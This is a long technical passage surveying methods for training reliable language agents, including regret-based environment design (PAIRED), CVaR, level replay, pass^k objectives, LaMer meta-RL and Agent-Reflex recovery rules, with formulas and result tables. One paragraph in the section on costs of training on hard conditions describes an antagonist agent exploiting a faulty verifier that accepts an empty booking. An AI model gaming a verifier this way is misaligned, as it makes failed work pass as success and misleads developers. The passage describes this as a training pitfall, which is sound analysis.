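Worst-case training fails when some conditions make success impossible. If the reservation system is sometimes completely down, every agent's worst case is 0, so the criterion can't distinguish the specialist from the all-rounder. A program that searches for the worst condition would choose the outage every time, which would give GRPO no learning signal. CVaR has the same problem if outages fill the selected share of worst cases. Regret avoids it because the best achievable result during an outage is also 0, so every agent's regret there is 0.

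*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of how the worst-case criterion can also select the wrong policy. The first policy scores 0 under both of two conditions. The second scores 100 under one condition and −1 under the other, where success is impossible. The worst-case criterion selects the first policy because its lowest score is 0 rather than −1. Minimax regret selects the second because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the first.

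Dennis and colleagues prove a general version of this. If rewards clearly separate success from failure, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimizing the largest regret selects such a policy. Maximizing the average does not guarantee this. In another of their examples, a policy that succeeds under all five conditions with a score of 75 has a lower average than one that scores 100 under four and 0 under the fifth.

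The assumption that such a policy exists is strong. For example, an ambiguous request may have two reasonable readings, and an agent that cannot ask which one is meant has to guess. Regret is also hard to measure, because nobody knows the best achievable result in a complicated environment.

### EPOpt and the worst tenth of rollouts

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, trained simulated robots with CVaR. Each round of training has four steps.

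1. The software draws 240 versions of the robot, with different masses, ground friction and joint properties.
2. The policy makes one attempt with each version.
3. The software ranks the attempts by total reward and keeps the worst share, $\epsilon$.
4. The algorithm updates the policy using only those attempts.

The researchers tested the policies for a one-legged hopping robot on a grid of physical conditions.

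| Share of attempts used | Mean return | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,224 | 1,354 |
| Worst 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 |
| Worst 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 |

Using the worst 10 percent lowered the mean return by about 5 percent and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Using the worst 5 percent gave lower scores on both measures, possibly because each update then had only 12 attempts to learn from.

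Training with a small $\epsilon$ from the start was unstable. Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest that such updates mostly penalize bad attempts and may prevent the exploration needed to find good ones. They therefore used all the attempts for the first 100 rounds and only the chosen share for the next 100. Even when body mass was fixed in training, the policies worked across a range of masses, though less well than when it had varied.

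EPOpt's procedure does not transfer directly to agents that receive a reward of 1 or 0. The hopping robot's return is a continuous number that depends strongly on which body it has. With binary rewards, the worst rollouts are simply the failures, whatever caused them. If $f$ is the overall failure rate, CVaR over individual rollouts is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{f}{\alpha}\right)$$

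The specialist and the all-rounder both fail in 11.5 percent of rollouts, so both score 0.425 at $\alpha = 20$ percent. To tell them apart, the training system has to group rollouts by condition and rank the conditions, which requires several rollouts per condition.

### PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues developed PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) to estimate regret during training. It trains the protagonist, which is the agent the developer wants, alongside a second agent called the antagonist and an adversary that designs environments.

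1. The adversary chooses the features of an environment, such as the position of every wall in a maze.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The software estimates regret as the antagonist's best reward minus the protagonist's average reward.
4. The updates train the adversary and the antagonist to increase this difference and the protagonist to reduce it.

An impossible maze earns the adversary nothing, because both agents fail. The adversary earns more when the antagonist solves a maze and the protagonist does not. It earns the most from the easiest such maze, because the reward for solving a maze includes a bonus for speed. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to design harder mazes, which creates a curriculum. If training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly play their best response, the protagonist's policy minimizes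 the largest regret. However, training is not guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium.

The researchers tested the trained agents on mazes designed by people. Each result comes from five training runs with ten trials each.

| Training | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |
| Worst-case adversary | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

Random walls rarely form corridors, so randomization gave agents little practice with mazes. In another experiment, an adversary pushed on the joints of a hopping robot. When the researchers removed the limits on the adversary's strength, the worst-case adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable.

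The adversary still needs to produce some solvable environments at first. In one version of the maze builder, random choices tended to produce impossible mazes. Agents trained with that version solved paths about 2 steps long, compared with about 15 in the version the researchers used. Training could stall in the same way if a language model writes mostly broken booking tasks at first.

Randomness in the environment can also distort the regret estimate. Suppose the protagonist and antagonist each succeed half the time because a tool fails at random, and each makes four attempts. In 94 percent of cases, the antagonist succeeds at least once, so its best reward is 1. The protagonist's average reward is 0.5. The estimated regret therefore averages about 0.44, even though the two agents are equally good. An adversary could earn a high reward by making outcomes depend on luck.

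Later methods estimate regret differently, but the problem remains. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that current estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that this gets worse as the environment gets larger. Their new estimate outperformed existing ones in their tests.

### Prioritized level replay

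*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced a method for when a training system can repeat an environment but cannot design one. The method needs only a way to return to a particular level, such as a random seed.

1. Before each episode, the software decides whether to draw a new level or replay an old one.
2. The agent plays the level, and the algorithm later uses the episode to update the policy.
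3. The software gives the level a score, which is the average size of the error in the agent's predictions of its own future reward.
4. When it replays a level, the software favours those with high scores and those it has not used for a long time.

The probability of replaying level $i$ is

$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,P_S(i) + \rho\,P_C(i), \qquad P_S(i) \propto \left(\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

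where $P_C$ grows with the time since the level's last use. An agent that always solves a level predicts success correctly, and an agent that always fails predicts failure correctly. Errors are largest on levels at the limit of its ability. With the settings for the Procgen games ($\beta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.1$), about 90 percent of replays go to whichever level has the highest score at that moment. Its score changes after each attempt, so another level soon takes its place.

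Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games. On new levels, level replay raised scores by 28 percent on average over choosing levels uniformly, and by 76 percent when combined with a method that alters the images. These averages depend heavily on a few games. With level replay alone, the score in BigFish almost tripled, while the median game improved by about 9 percent. With the two methods combined, most of the gain came from BigFish and Dodgeball, and the other 14 games improved by about 30 percent on average.

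GRPO has no model that predicts future reward, so developers of language agents need another score. A simple substitute is the average distance of the rewards from their group mean, which is $2p(1-p)$ for a task with success probability $p$. It is largest when the agent succeeds half the time, which is also the difficulty that GenEnv's simulator targets. The score is zero for any task the agent always fails, whether or not the task is possible. PAIRED's antagonist can sometimes find the possible ones, but this requires training a second agent.

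### Training on pass^k

Succeeding on every run of a task is a different goal from succeeding under hard conditions. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested current models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89 percent of the tasks at least once (pass@20), the highest share of any model, but it solved only 17.60 percent on all 20 runs (pass^20). It therefore had both successes and failures on more than three quarters of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, with 58.31 percent, but second on pass^20, with 46.89 percent.

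A developer could use pass^k itself as the training objective. For a task with success probability $p$, the gradients follow from the chain rule:

$$\nabla\, p^k = k\,p^{k-1}\,\nabla p, \qquad \nabla\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k\,(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

The factor in front of $\nabla p$ is the weight that a task receives relative to ordinary training on average success. For $k = 4$, the weights are:

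| Success probability | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 2.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 1.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.37 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 0.004 |

Training on pass^4 gives a task the agent solves 90 percent of the time about 27 times the weight of one it solves 30 percent of the time, so it mostly turns frequent successes into near-certain ones. Training on pass@4 instead gives the most weight to tasks the agent rarely solves.

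The size of $\nabla p$ also matters, because a success rate near 0 or 1 is harder to change. If $\nabla p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, as in a simple logistic model, the gradient is largest for tasks with a success rate of 80 percent under pass^4 training, 50 percent under ordinary training and 20 percent under pass@4 training.

Training on pass^k does not protect against rare conditions. If all four runs of a task share the same condition, the specialist's pass^4 is $0.9 \times 0.95^4 + 0.1 \times 0.30^4 \approx 0.73$, and the all-rounder's is 0.62. The objective favours the specialist, even though it fails most of the time when the system is overloaded. If the condition is drawn independently for each run, both agents have a pass^4 of $0.885^4$, or 0.61. A developer who wants reliability across both repeated runs and conditions could calculate pass^k separately for each condition and maximize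 the lowest value, which is 0.01 for the specialist and 0.32 for the all-rounder.

Estimating the gradient requires many rollouts. An unbiased estimate from $n$ rollouts with $c$ successes gives each successful rollout a weight proportional to

$$\binom{c-1}{k-1} \Big/ \binom{n-1}{k-1}$$

With eight rollouts and $k = 4$, the weight is zero unless at least four rollouts succeed. If the agent succeeds at a task 30 percent of the time, only 19 percent of groups will have four or more successes. A developer could begin with ordinary training and increase $k$ as the agent improves.

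With GRPO, a developer would also have to remove the division of advantages by their standard deviation to get the weights in the table. In large groups, this division multiplies each task's weight by about $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 3.3 for tasks at 10 or 90 percent and 2 for those at 50 percent. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) also leaves out the division, but does so because it introduces bias.

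Researchers have paid much more attention to training language models directly on pass@k, as in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025), than to training language agents on pass^k, where experiments seem to be rare. With binary rewards, pass^k is the expected minimum of $k$ rewards, so general methods for training on order statistics, such as *OrderGrad* (2026), could in principle optimize it.

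Results with pass@k suggest caution about using a test metric as the training objective. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses how the extra weight that pass@k training puts on hard prompts can lower average success. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), directly optimizing pass@16 gave a lower pass@16 score than combining signals from many values of $k$. Training on pass^4 may likewise not be the best way to raise it.

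### Risk within a task and risk across conditions

Several methods for training language models are described as risk-averse, but their effect depends on whether they measure risk within a task or across tasks. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objective that calculates CVaR over the responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. With binary rewards and $\alpha$ at 20 percent, a prompt that the model answers correctly less than 80 percent of the time would contribute nothing, because its worst 20 percent of responses are all failures. As with pass^k, training would focus on tasks that the model almost always completes. Hard prompts still count when the rewards are graded scores from a reward model, as they often are in such work.

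Another approach replaces average reward with $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]$, where $r$ is the reward. According to *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026), a positive $\beta$ encourages risk-seeking. With binary rewards and $\beta = 3$, a task with a 30 percent success rate gets 2.7 times the weight of one with a 90 percent success rate. Changing $\beta$ to $-3$ gives the 90 percent task about five times the weight of the 30 percent task. One reason to choose a positive value is to improve exploration, which is the aim of *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*.

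Risk-averse training across tasks gives more weight to the hard ones. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses an adversary that shifts training toward the groups of prompts with the highest average loss. A second adversary assigns more rollouts to hard prompts while keeping the average number per prompt fixed. For Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, each method raised pass@8 by about 9 to 13 percent over GRPO. These results are only indirect evidence about agent reliability, because the reasoning problems involved no tools that could fail and pass@8 does not measure consistency.

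### Experiments with language agents

The evidence that these objectives make language agents more reliable is thin. Most related work uses a language model to generate tasks and selects those of suitable difficulty. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) traces this work back to PAIRED and treats regret as having the same purpose as newer measures of how much a model can learn from a task. One of its examples, ZeroGUI, generates tasks for whatever software interface is on the screen and estimates rewards from screenshots. A program that creates both tasks and rewards may select a task that seems hard only because it was graded incorrectly.

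*COvolve* (2026) is closer to adversarial training. Language models generate both policies and environments in a two-player game, where the goal for the policies is the best possible result in the hardest environment. Because this objective depends on the worst case, it is important to exclude impossible environments.

*GRADUS* (2026) reports repeated success (pass^3) for an agent trained with reinforcement learning on an automatically built curriculum. On τ²-Bench, the agent's average success was 0.89 and its pass^3 was 0.78. Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same average, 0.90, but a higher pass^3 of 0.82. An agent trained on a curriculum can therefore have a high average and still be less consistent than a competitor with a similar average. On a second suite, CAR, the trained agent had the higher pass^3, 0.71 against 0.64. The comparison with Claude does not show how much the curriculum contributed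 to the trained agent's average or pass^3.

In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) tested grouping rollouts by condition, giving every rollout in a GRPO group the same schedule of random tool faults. This removes the differences in reward that come from different schedules, without changing each rollout's chance of meeting any particular fault.

For a 2-billion-parameter agent, this raised the final success rate under faults by an average of 5.1 percentage points, with a gain in all three pairs of training runs. It did not meet the criterion for faster learning that Sakib had registered in advance. Shared faults did not make the training conditions harder, but the same grouping would let a training system estimate the agent's success rate under each fault schedule and train again on the schedules with the lowest rates.

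### The costs of training on hard conditions

Training for hard conditions, like using wide randomization ranges, can lower average performance. If overloads occur in only 2 percent of cases, the specialist averages 93.7 percent and the all-rounder 89.7 percent. The all-rounder could still be the better choice if a failed booking during an overload charges the customer twice. Neither the worst-case criterion nor regret depends on how often a condition occurs. CVaR does, because a condition that occurs in 1 percent of cases makes up at most a tenth of the worst 10 percent.

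Reliable agents also need more rollouts per task, because failures become rare. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the probability that a group of $G$ independent rollouts contains both a success and a failure:

$$q_G(p) = 1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

Under GRPO, a group of attempts provides a learning signal only if it includes both successes and failures. At a 90 percent success rate, 57 percent of groups of eight meet this condition. At 99 percent, only 8 percent do. Groups of 32 would raise this to 28 percent but require four times as many attempts.

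With few rollouts per condition, the software may select conditions that look hard only by chance. Suppose an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time under each of 50 conditions, and the software tries each one eight times. There is a 94 percent chance that at least one condition shows four or fewer successes. The software would then focus training on a condition that is no harder than the others. Running new rollouts before each selection would reduce this error but use more computation.

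Selecting hard tasks also increases the share of broken ones. If a bug makes 2 percent of generated tasks impossible, and the software selects the 10 percent with the lowest success rates, about one in five selected tasks is broken. Selecting by regret excludes tasks that every agent fails, but it can favour tasks with a faulty verifier. If the antagonist discovers that the verifier accepts an empty booking, the estimated regret is high and the adversary creates more tasks with the same flaw.

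Finally, a condition can be solvable but unrealistic. An adversary that controls a simulated customer might make her change her mind nine times because the antagonist handles this and the protagonist does not. The protagonist may then learn to ask for confirmation at every step, which would annoy ordinary customers. Developers can limit the adversary to faults and requests that appear in real logs, and they can keep ordinary conditions in training, as NoisyAgent does with its clean rollouts. *DiscoGen* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the agent trains on both high-scoring and uniformly random environments.

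## Training agents to adapt and to recover from errors

An agent can cope with a change in conditions by ignoring it or responding to it. If the confirmation button on a booking site moves, an agent that finds buttons by their labels can ignore the change, because it still has to click the same button. If the reservation lookup starts to time out, the agent has to notice and respond, for example by repeating the call or searching by the customer's email address.

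Randomizing a feature of the environment in training can teach an agent to ignore it or to respond to it. The agent learns to ignore the feature when the best action is the same whatever its value. It can learn to respond when the best action depends on the feature and something in the agent's history $h_t$ reveals the value. A timeout produces an error message, but other conditions stay hidden unless the agent uses a step to check for them.

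### Gathering information before acting

Suppose a booking agent trains on ten airlines. At some, the "bags" field in the booking tool means all of the customer's bags, and at others it means only the bags she pays for. The prompt names the airline, so the agent can memorize each airline's convention. Once it has, calling a help tool that explains the field lowers the success rate at all ten airlines from 100 to 98 percent, because 2 percent of customers give up during the extra wait. Training therefore discourages the agent from calling it.

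At an eleventh airline, the agent can only guess what the field means, so entering a number immediately succeeds 70 percent of the time. Calling the help tool first succeeds 98 percent of the time. The call is therefore the best choice at an unfamiliar airline, even though it was never worthwhile at the ones the agent knew.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, describe this situation as an epistemic POMDP. "Epistemic" means that the hidden part of the state comes from gaps in the agent's knowledge. A limited set of training environments $\mathcal{D}$ is compatible with many possible versions of a new one, and each version $\mathcal{M}$ has a probability $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$. Every episode takes place in one of these versions, and the agent does not know which. Its expected score is

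$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\big]$$

If the probabilities are accurate, this is also the agent's expected score in the new environment. The researchers prove that the policy with the highest expected score may take actions, like the call to the help tool, that are not the best in any possible version. This policy generally needs memory too, because each response is evidence about which version the agent is in.

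An experiment with pictures of clothing demonstrated the need for memory. An agent had to guess the label of a picture until it was right, and lost a point for each wrong guess. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it one answer per picture, so when its first guess about a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess indefinitely, like a booking agent that keeps resubmitting a rejected form. Another version of the agent tried labels in order from most to least likely. Both versions did equally well on the training pictures, but the second did better on new ones.

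Ghosh and colleagues also developed LEEP, a training method that trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalizes each for differing from a combination of all four. They tested it on four Procgen games with 200 training levels each. On new levels, it scored higher than PPO in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of the game Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. These results support taking uncertainty into account, but they do not test information gathering, because LEEP's combined policy chooses actions from the current state alone. It can spread probability across several actions but has no memory of what it has already tried.

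### Rewarding improvement across attempts

A language agent's input includes its earlier actions and their results, which serve as a memory. Meta-reinforcement learning rewards the agent for using this memory to improve over several attempts at a task. The agent adapts to one task in an inner loop, while an outer loop updates its weights so that it adapts better across many tasks. Some earlier methods also updated the weights in the inner loop, but a language agent can adapt by adding text to its input.

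Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, apply this idea in a method called LaMer.

1. The agent attempts a task. If it succeeds, the trial ends.
2. If it fails, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt.
3. The software resets the task to the same starting state. The agent tries again with the earlier attempt and the reflection in its input, up to a total of three attempts.
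4. The algorithm credits each action with the rewards from its own attempt and a discounted share of the rewards from later attempts.
5. The update changes the weights as in ordinary reinforcement learning. It also trains the reflections, using the reward from the attempt that follows.

If $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from step $t$ to the end of attempt $n$, the action at that step receives the return

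$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

where $N$ is the maximum number of attempts, numbered from 0, and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is usually 0.6. An action in a failed first attempt therefore earns 60 percent of the reward if the second attempt succeeds, and 36 percent if only the third does. This gives the agent a reason to try something informative even when it may fail.

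The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on three environments. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them stuck. In MineSweeper, the player must open every safe cell on a board with hidden mines. In Webshop, the agent searches a simulated store for a product that matches a description. The ordinary methods used 24 independent attempts per task, and LaMer used eight trials of up to three attempts each. The strongest ordinary method was GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization), which LaMer also uses for its updates. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts. Reflexion prompts the untrained model to reflect on its failures.

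| Environment | Attempts allowed | Reflexion, no training | GRPO | GiGPO | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | One | 6.4 | 22.9 | 41.6 | 42.4 |
| Sokoban | Two | 9.8 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 52.0 |
| Sokoban | Three | 12.1 | 27.0 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | One | 5.5 | 36.3 | 52.0 | 44.1 |
| MineSweeper | Two | 7.2 | 40.0 | 54.9 | 66.4 |
| MineSweeper | Three | 9.8 | 40.4 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | One | 2.7 | 72.9 | 73.4 | 67.8 |
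| Webshop | Two | 3.3 | 73.0 | 74.6 | 84.4 |
| Webshop | Three | 3.5 | 73.0 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

After failing a MineSweeper board once, the LaMer agent solved it on the second attempt about 40 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for GiGPO. Part of the reason is that the mines stay in the same places, so an agent that hits one can avoid it on the next attempt. In Sokoban, the player can see the whole board, so the gain there must come from better planning.

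LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt in MineSweeper and Webshop. This follows from its objective, which also counts later attempts. If we ignore the discount within each attempt and scale the reward to 1, LaMer's MineSweeper results score $0.441 + 0.6 \times 0.223 + 0.36 \times 0.080 \approx 0.60$ on this objective, and GiGPO's score 0.54. On the first attempt alone, GiGPO scores higher, at 0.52 to LaMer's 0.44.

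The ordinary agents in the table had no record of their earlier attempts. When the researchers gave the GiGPO agent its past attempts and reflections, its success within three attempts rose to 47.9 percent in Sokoban and 60.4 percent in MineSweeper, but fell to 74.0 percent in Webshop. LaMer's lead shrank to 8 points in Sokoban and 14 in MineSweeper, so memory alone explains some, but not most, of the original difference in those games.

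### What LaMer learns and where it applies

Reflections seem to be more useful to the LaMer agent than a full record of past attempts. With reflections alone, it solved 56.4 percent of Sokoban tasks, 80.5 percent of MineSweeper boards and 92.8 percent of Webshop tasks within three attempts. With past attempts alone, the figures were 34.8, 69.5 and 89.3 percent. Adding past attempts to the reflections did not improve its results in any environment. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a short reflection gives more focused guidance.

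However, the reflections are not always sound. In one published MineSweeper example, the agent recommends a cell because it is not next to any open cell, then says the same cell is next to an open cell marked 2. Reflections can therefore accompany better results without reliably explaining them.

The researchers then made the games harder by adding boxes and mines. LaMer outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning at every level, by 10 points on the hardest Sokoban tasks and 5 on the hardest MineSweeper boards. The researchers also trained agents on four kinds of household task in ALFWorld and tested them on two others. The table shows success rates in percent.

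| Training | Four trained kinds, average | Cooling an object | Placing two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5 | 42.8 | 21.2 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 83.3 | 58.1 | 36.0 |
| LaMer | 94.4 | 81.0 | 50.2 |

LaMer's lead over ordinary training is larger in percentage points on the new kinds of task, but ordinary training also failed more often on them. LaMer had about two thirds fewer failures than ordinary training on the trained kinds and about a third fewer on the new ones. The new tasks are also similar to the trained ones. For example, the agent had trained on heating an object and putting it somewhere, and the new task of cooling an object takes place in the same simulated houses.

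With a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, LaMer beat GiGPO even on the first attempt, by 17.6 to 5.9 percent in Sokoban and 47.7 to 39.1 percent in MineSweeper. The lower first-attempt scores with Qwen3-4B therefore don't occur with every model. LaMer agents also took more varied routes through a task than agents with ordinary training. That variety helps exploration, but it would lower the trajectory consistency that Rabanser and colleagues measure.

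Training took about twice as long as ordinary reinforcement learning because the attempts in a trial have to run one after another. An earlier version of *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, gave a figure of two to three times.

LaMer assumes that the environment reveals whether an attempt failed and then returns everything to the starting state. A programmer can often provide both by running tests and restoring the old files. For an agent that books or buys things, the reset is the main obstacle, because a failed first attempt may mean that the customer has bought the wrong shoes. Its developers could still use LaMer's objective by treating a group of harmless lookups as the first attempt and the purchase as the last.

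### Extracting recovery rules from failed runs

Agent-Reflex teaches recovery within a single attempt. Dong and colleagues start by collecting successful and failed runs of the same task and comparing them.

1. They build 557 environments based on widely used tool services, with 60 tasks in each, and replace tool responses with errors at a rate of 20 percent.
2. Nine models, with 4 to 284 billion parameters, attempt the tasks.
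3. A verifier and an analyzer model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) judge each run, and the researchers discard runs where the two disagree. In failed runs, the analyzer also marks the first wrong step, and the software keeps a snapshot of the environment from just before it.
4. The software pairs successes with failures on the same task under the same injected faults. The pairs for each environment have to come from at least five different tasks.
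5. The analyzer looks for recurring mistakes in each environment's pairs and writes rules for avoiding or correcting them.

Pairing runs of the same task removes differences in difficulty, so the analyzer can look for the decision that separated success from failure. The process produced 1,170 rules, or about two per environment. In a hotel-booking environment, for example, some agents started a booking without checking that the rate was still available. The extracted rule requires the agent to reread the rate and the booking record, and to treat a payment link as the start of a booking, not as proof of payment.

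The researchers then use the rules to create examples for supervised fine-tuning.

| Type of example | Where the run resumes | Extra help while generating it | Input stored for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Just before the first wrong step | The rule | The history without the rule |
| Skill recovery | At the start of the task | The rule | The task without the rule |
| User correction | From the same snapshot, after the wrong turn in the conversation | A correction from a simulated user | The history and the correction |

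The software keeps an example only if the verifier accepts the finished task. The rule is removed from the stored input because a deployed agent will not have it. The model therefore has to learn to take the same corrective action from the history alone, rather than learning to follow a rule when someone supplies one. Qwen3-8B, the model being trained, produced all 54,000 training runs, although a stronger model wrote the rules.

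For a self-reflection example, the software restores the environment to a point before the agent's wrong step, so the example does not quite show the agent undoing its own mistake. If the mistake was to book two paid bags, the booking does not exist yet when the example begins. Earlier tool errors remain in the history, so the agent still learns how to respond to a failed lookup, but it gets less practice at repairing damage it has already done.

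### Token-level distillation

After fine-tuning, Agent-Reflex trains the model with reinforcement learning on 2,500 tasks from EnvScaler. Two of the eight rollouts in each group have faulty tools. GRPO still gives every step in a rollout the same advantage, whether the step was good or bad.

Distillation adds a separate signal for each token. The model first completes the rollout without any rule. The software then puts the environment's rules in the model's input and recalculates the probability of each token the model wrote. If $p_{\text{rule}}$ and $p$ are the probabilities with and without the rules, the weight of a token is

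$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \log p_{\text{rule}} - \log p$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the weight responds to the difference. With $\beta = 1$, a token whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 gets a weight of 0.75. One whose probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2 gets 0.25, and one whose probability stays the same gets 0.5. The update pushes up the probability of every token in the rollout in proportion to its weight. Since the probabilities of all possible tokens have to add up to one, over many rollouts the tokens that the rules favour gain at the expense of the others.

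In the booking example, a rule about checking the membership tier would make the agent less likely to enter the baggage immediately and more likely to look up the tier first. It would barely affect the probability of the agent correctly refusing to change the flight. Computing the extra signal takes one more pass through the model but no extra rollouts. However, a wrong rule would favour the wrong tokens in every rollout from that environment.

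### Results of Agent-Reflex

The table compares Agent-Reflex with its starting model and two methods that train in generated environments. All the trained models start from Qwen3-8B. ACEBench and ToolSandbox are two more suites of tool-use tasks.

| Method | VitaBench | τ²-Bench | BFCL | ACEBench | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4 | 26.2 | 40.4 | 54.0 | 69.1 | 40.2 |
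| EnvScaler | 15.8 | 37.9 | 47.6 | 72.5 | 80.5 | 50.9 |
| Agent-World | 14.5 | 54.6 | 51.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 | 53.6 |
| Agent-Reflex | 17.5 | 62.1 | 52.9 | 78.0 | 82.5 | 58.6 |

Agent-Reflex's lead over Agent-World on τ²-Bench came mostly from the telecom tasks, where it scored 71.9 against 50.9. It trailed on retail tasks, with 68.4 against 72.8. The researchers took many of the competing scores from other papers and reproduced the rest, so small differences mean little.

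On the τ² half of AgentNoiseBench, Agent-Reflex scored 38.4 percent with tool noise and 53.4 percent with user noise, compared with 20.8 and 33.4 percent for EnvScaler. Much of this lead comes from Agent-Reflex's better performance without noise. Under tool noise, Agent-Reflex kept 62 percent of its clean τ²-Bench score, while EnvScaler kept 55 percent and the untrained model 54 percent. The noisy test is also stricter, because a run counts as a failure if noise led the agent astray, even if it finished the task. Across both types of noise, Agent-Reflex was led astray in 28.5 percent of runs, EnvScaler in 44.8 percent and the untrained model in 56.1 percent.

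NoisyAgent scored higher than Agent-Reflex on the VitaBench half (14.2 percent against 12.3). Dong and colleagues point out that NoisyAgent trained in the domains of the test, while Agent-Reflex used none of the test environments. If that explains the difference, a company that can build a copy of its own system may gain more from training its agent there than from recovery rules learned elsewhere.

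The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows the average score over tool and user noise.

| Version | τ² half | VitaBench half |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 45.9 | 12.3 |
| No self-reflection examples | 41.3 | 8.9 |
| No skill-recovery examples | 42.4 | 10.2 |
| No user-correction examples | 43.0 | 10.9 |
| No token-level distillation | 43.7 | 9.5 |
| Distillation without token weights | 44.5 | 10.4 |

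Self-reflection examples mattered most on both halves. Every part helped, but no single part explains the method's success, since even the weakest version scored 41.3 on the τ² half, compared with 27.1 for EnvScaler and 20.2 for the untrained model. The ablations do not include a version trained only on successful runs from the same 557 environments, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from learning to recover and how much from practising in more environments.

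### Corrected examples and reflection without training

Other methods also train on corrected versions of failed runs but store the lesson differently. Agent-R, a 2025 method by Yuan and colleagues, searches over many continuations of a run and uses the model to choose where a correction should begin. It then trains the model on the corrected run and repeats the process. Each correction is specific to one run, whereas an Agent-Reflex rule draws on several tasks.

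In tests by Dong and colleagues, Agent-R scored 20.0 on the τ² half of AgentNoiseBench and 2.4 on the VitaBench half, no better than the untrained model's 20.2 and 4.4. This is weak evidence against Agent-R, because the scores come from a competitor's reproduction on test suites that the original paper did not use. The reproduction was needed because Agent-R's developers released neither an 8B model nor their training data.

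*PALADIN* (2025) focuses on tool failures and trains on runs annotated with recoveries. Its comparisons include an agent trained only on successful runs, which works well when tools work but has no training in recovery, and ToolReflect, which learns from pairs of errors and corrections to label tool calls as valid or invalid. Correcting a single call can fix a misspelled argument, but it helps less when the call was valid and the whole plan was wrong. Agent-Reflex's skill-recovery examples address that case by restarting the task.

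Reflexion adds the agent's own criticism of a failed attempt to its input, without changing the model's weights. The results for small models are mixed. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the τ²-Bench score from 26.2 to 34.5 but lowered the VitaBench score from 11.4 to 6.8. For Qwen3-4B, it made almost no difference in LaMer's three environments. In one of them, Sokoban, the model solved 12.1 percent of tasks within three attempts with Reflexion and 12.9 percent without it. Dong and colleagues argue that the model writing the criticism has the same misunderstandings that caused the failure.

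Larger models can make better use of another attempt, as GPT-5 did when Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let it retry failed OSWorld tasks. The case for training models to reflect is therefore strongest for small ones.

### Corrections from users and deployed agents

A deployed agent can learn from its failures and from its users' occasional corrections. Agent-Reflex imitates these corrections with GPT-4.1, which plays a user and rewrites a recovery rule as an ordinary message. Some messages are vague, give only part of the answer or contain deliberately bad advice, so the agent cannot learn to obey every correction. The verifier still has to accept the result.

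These simulated users know more than real ones. They correct the agent right after its first wrong step, using a rule based on successful and failed runs. A real customer sees only the agent's messages and may not discover an incorrect baggage charge until she reads her card statement a month later.

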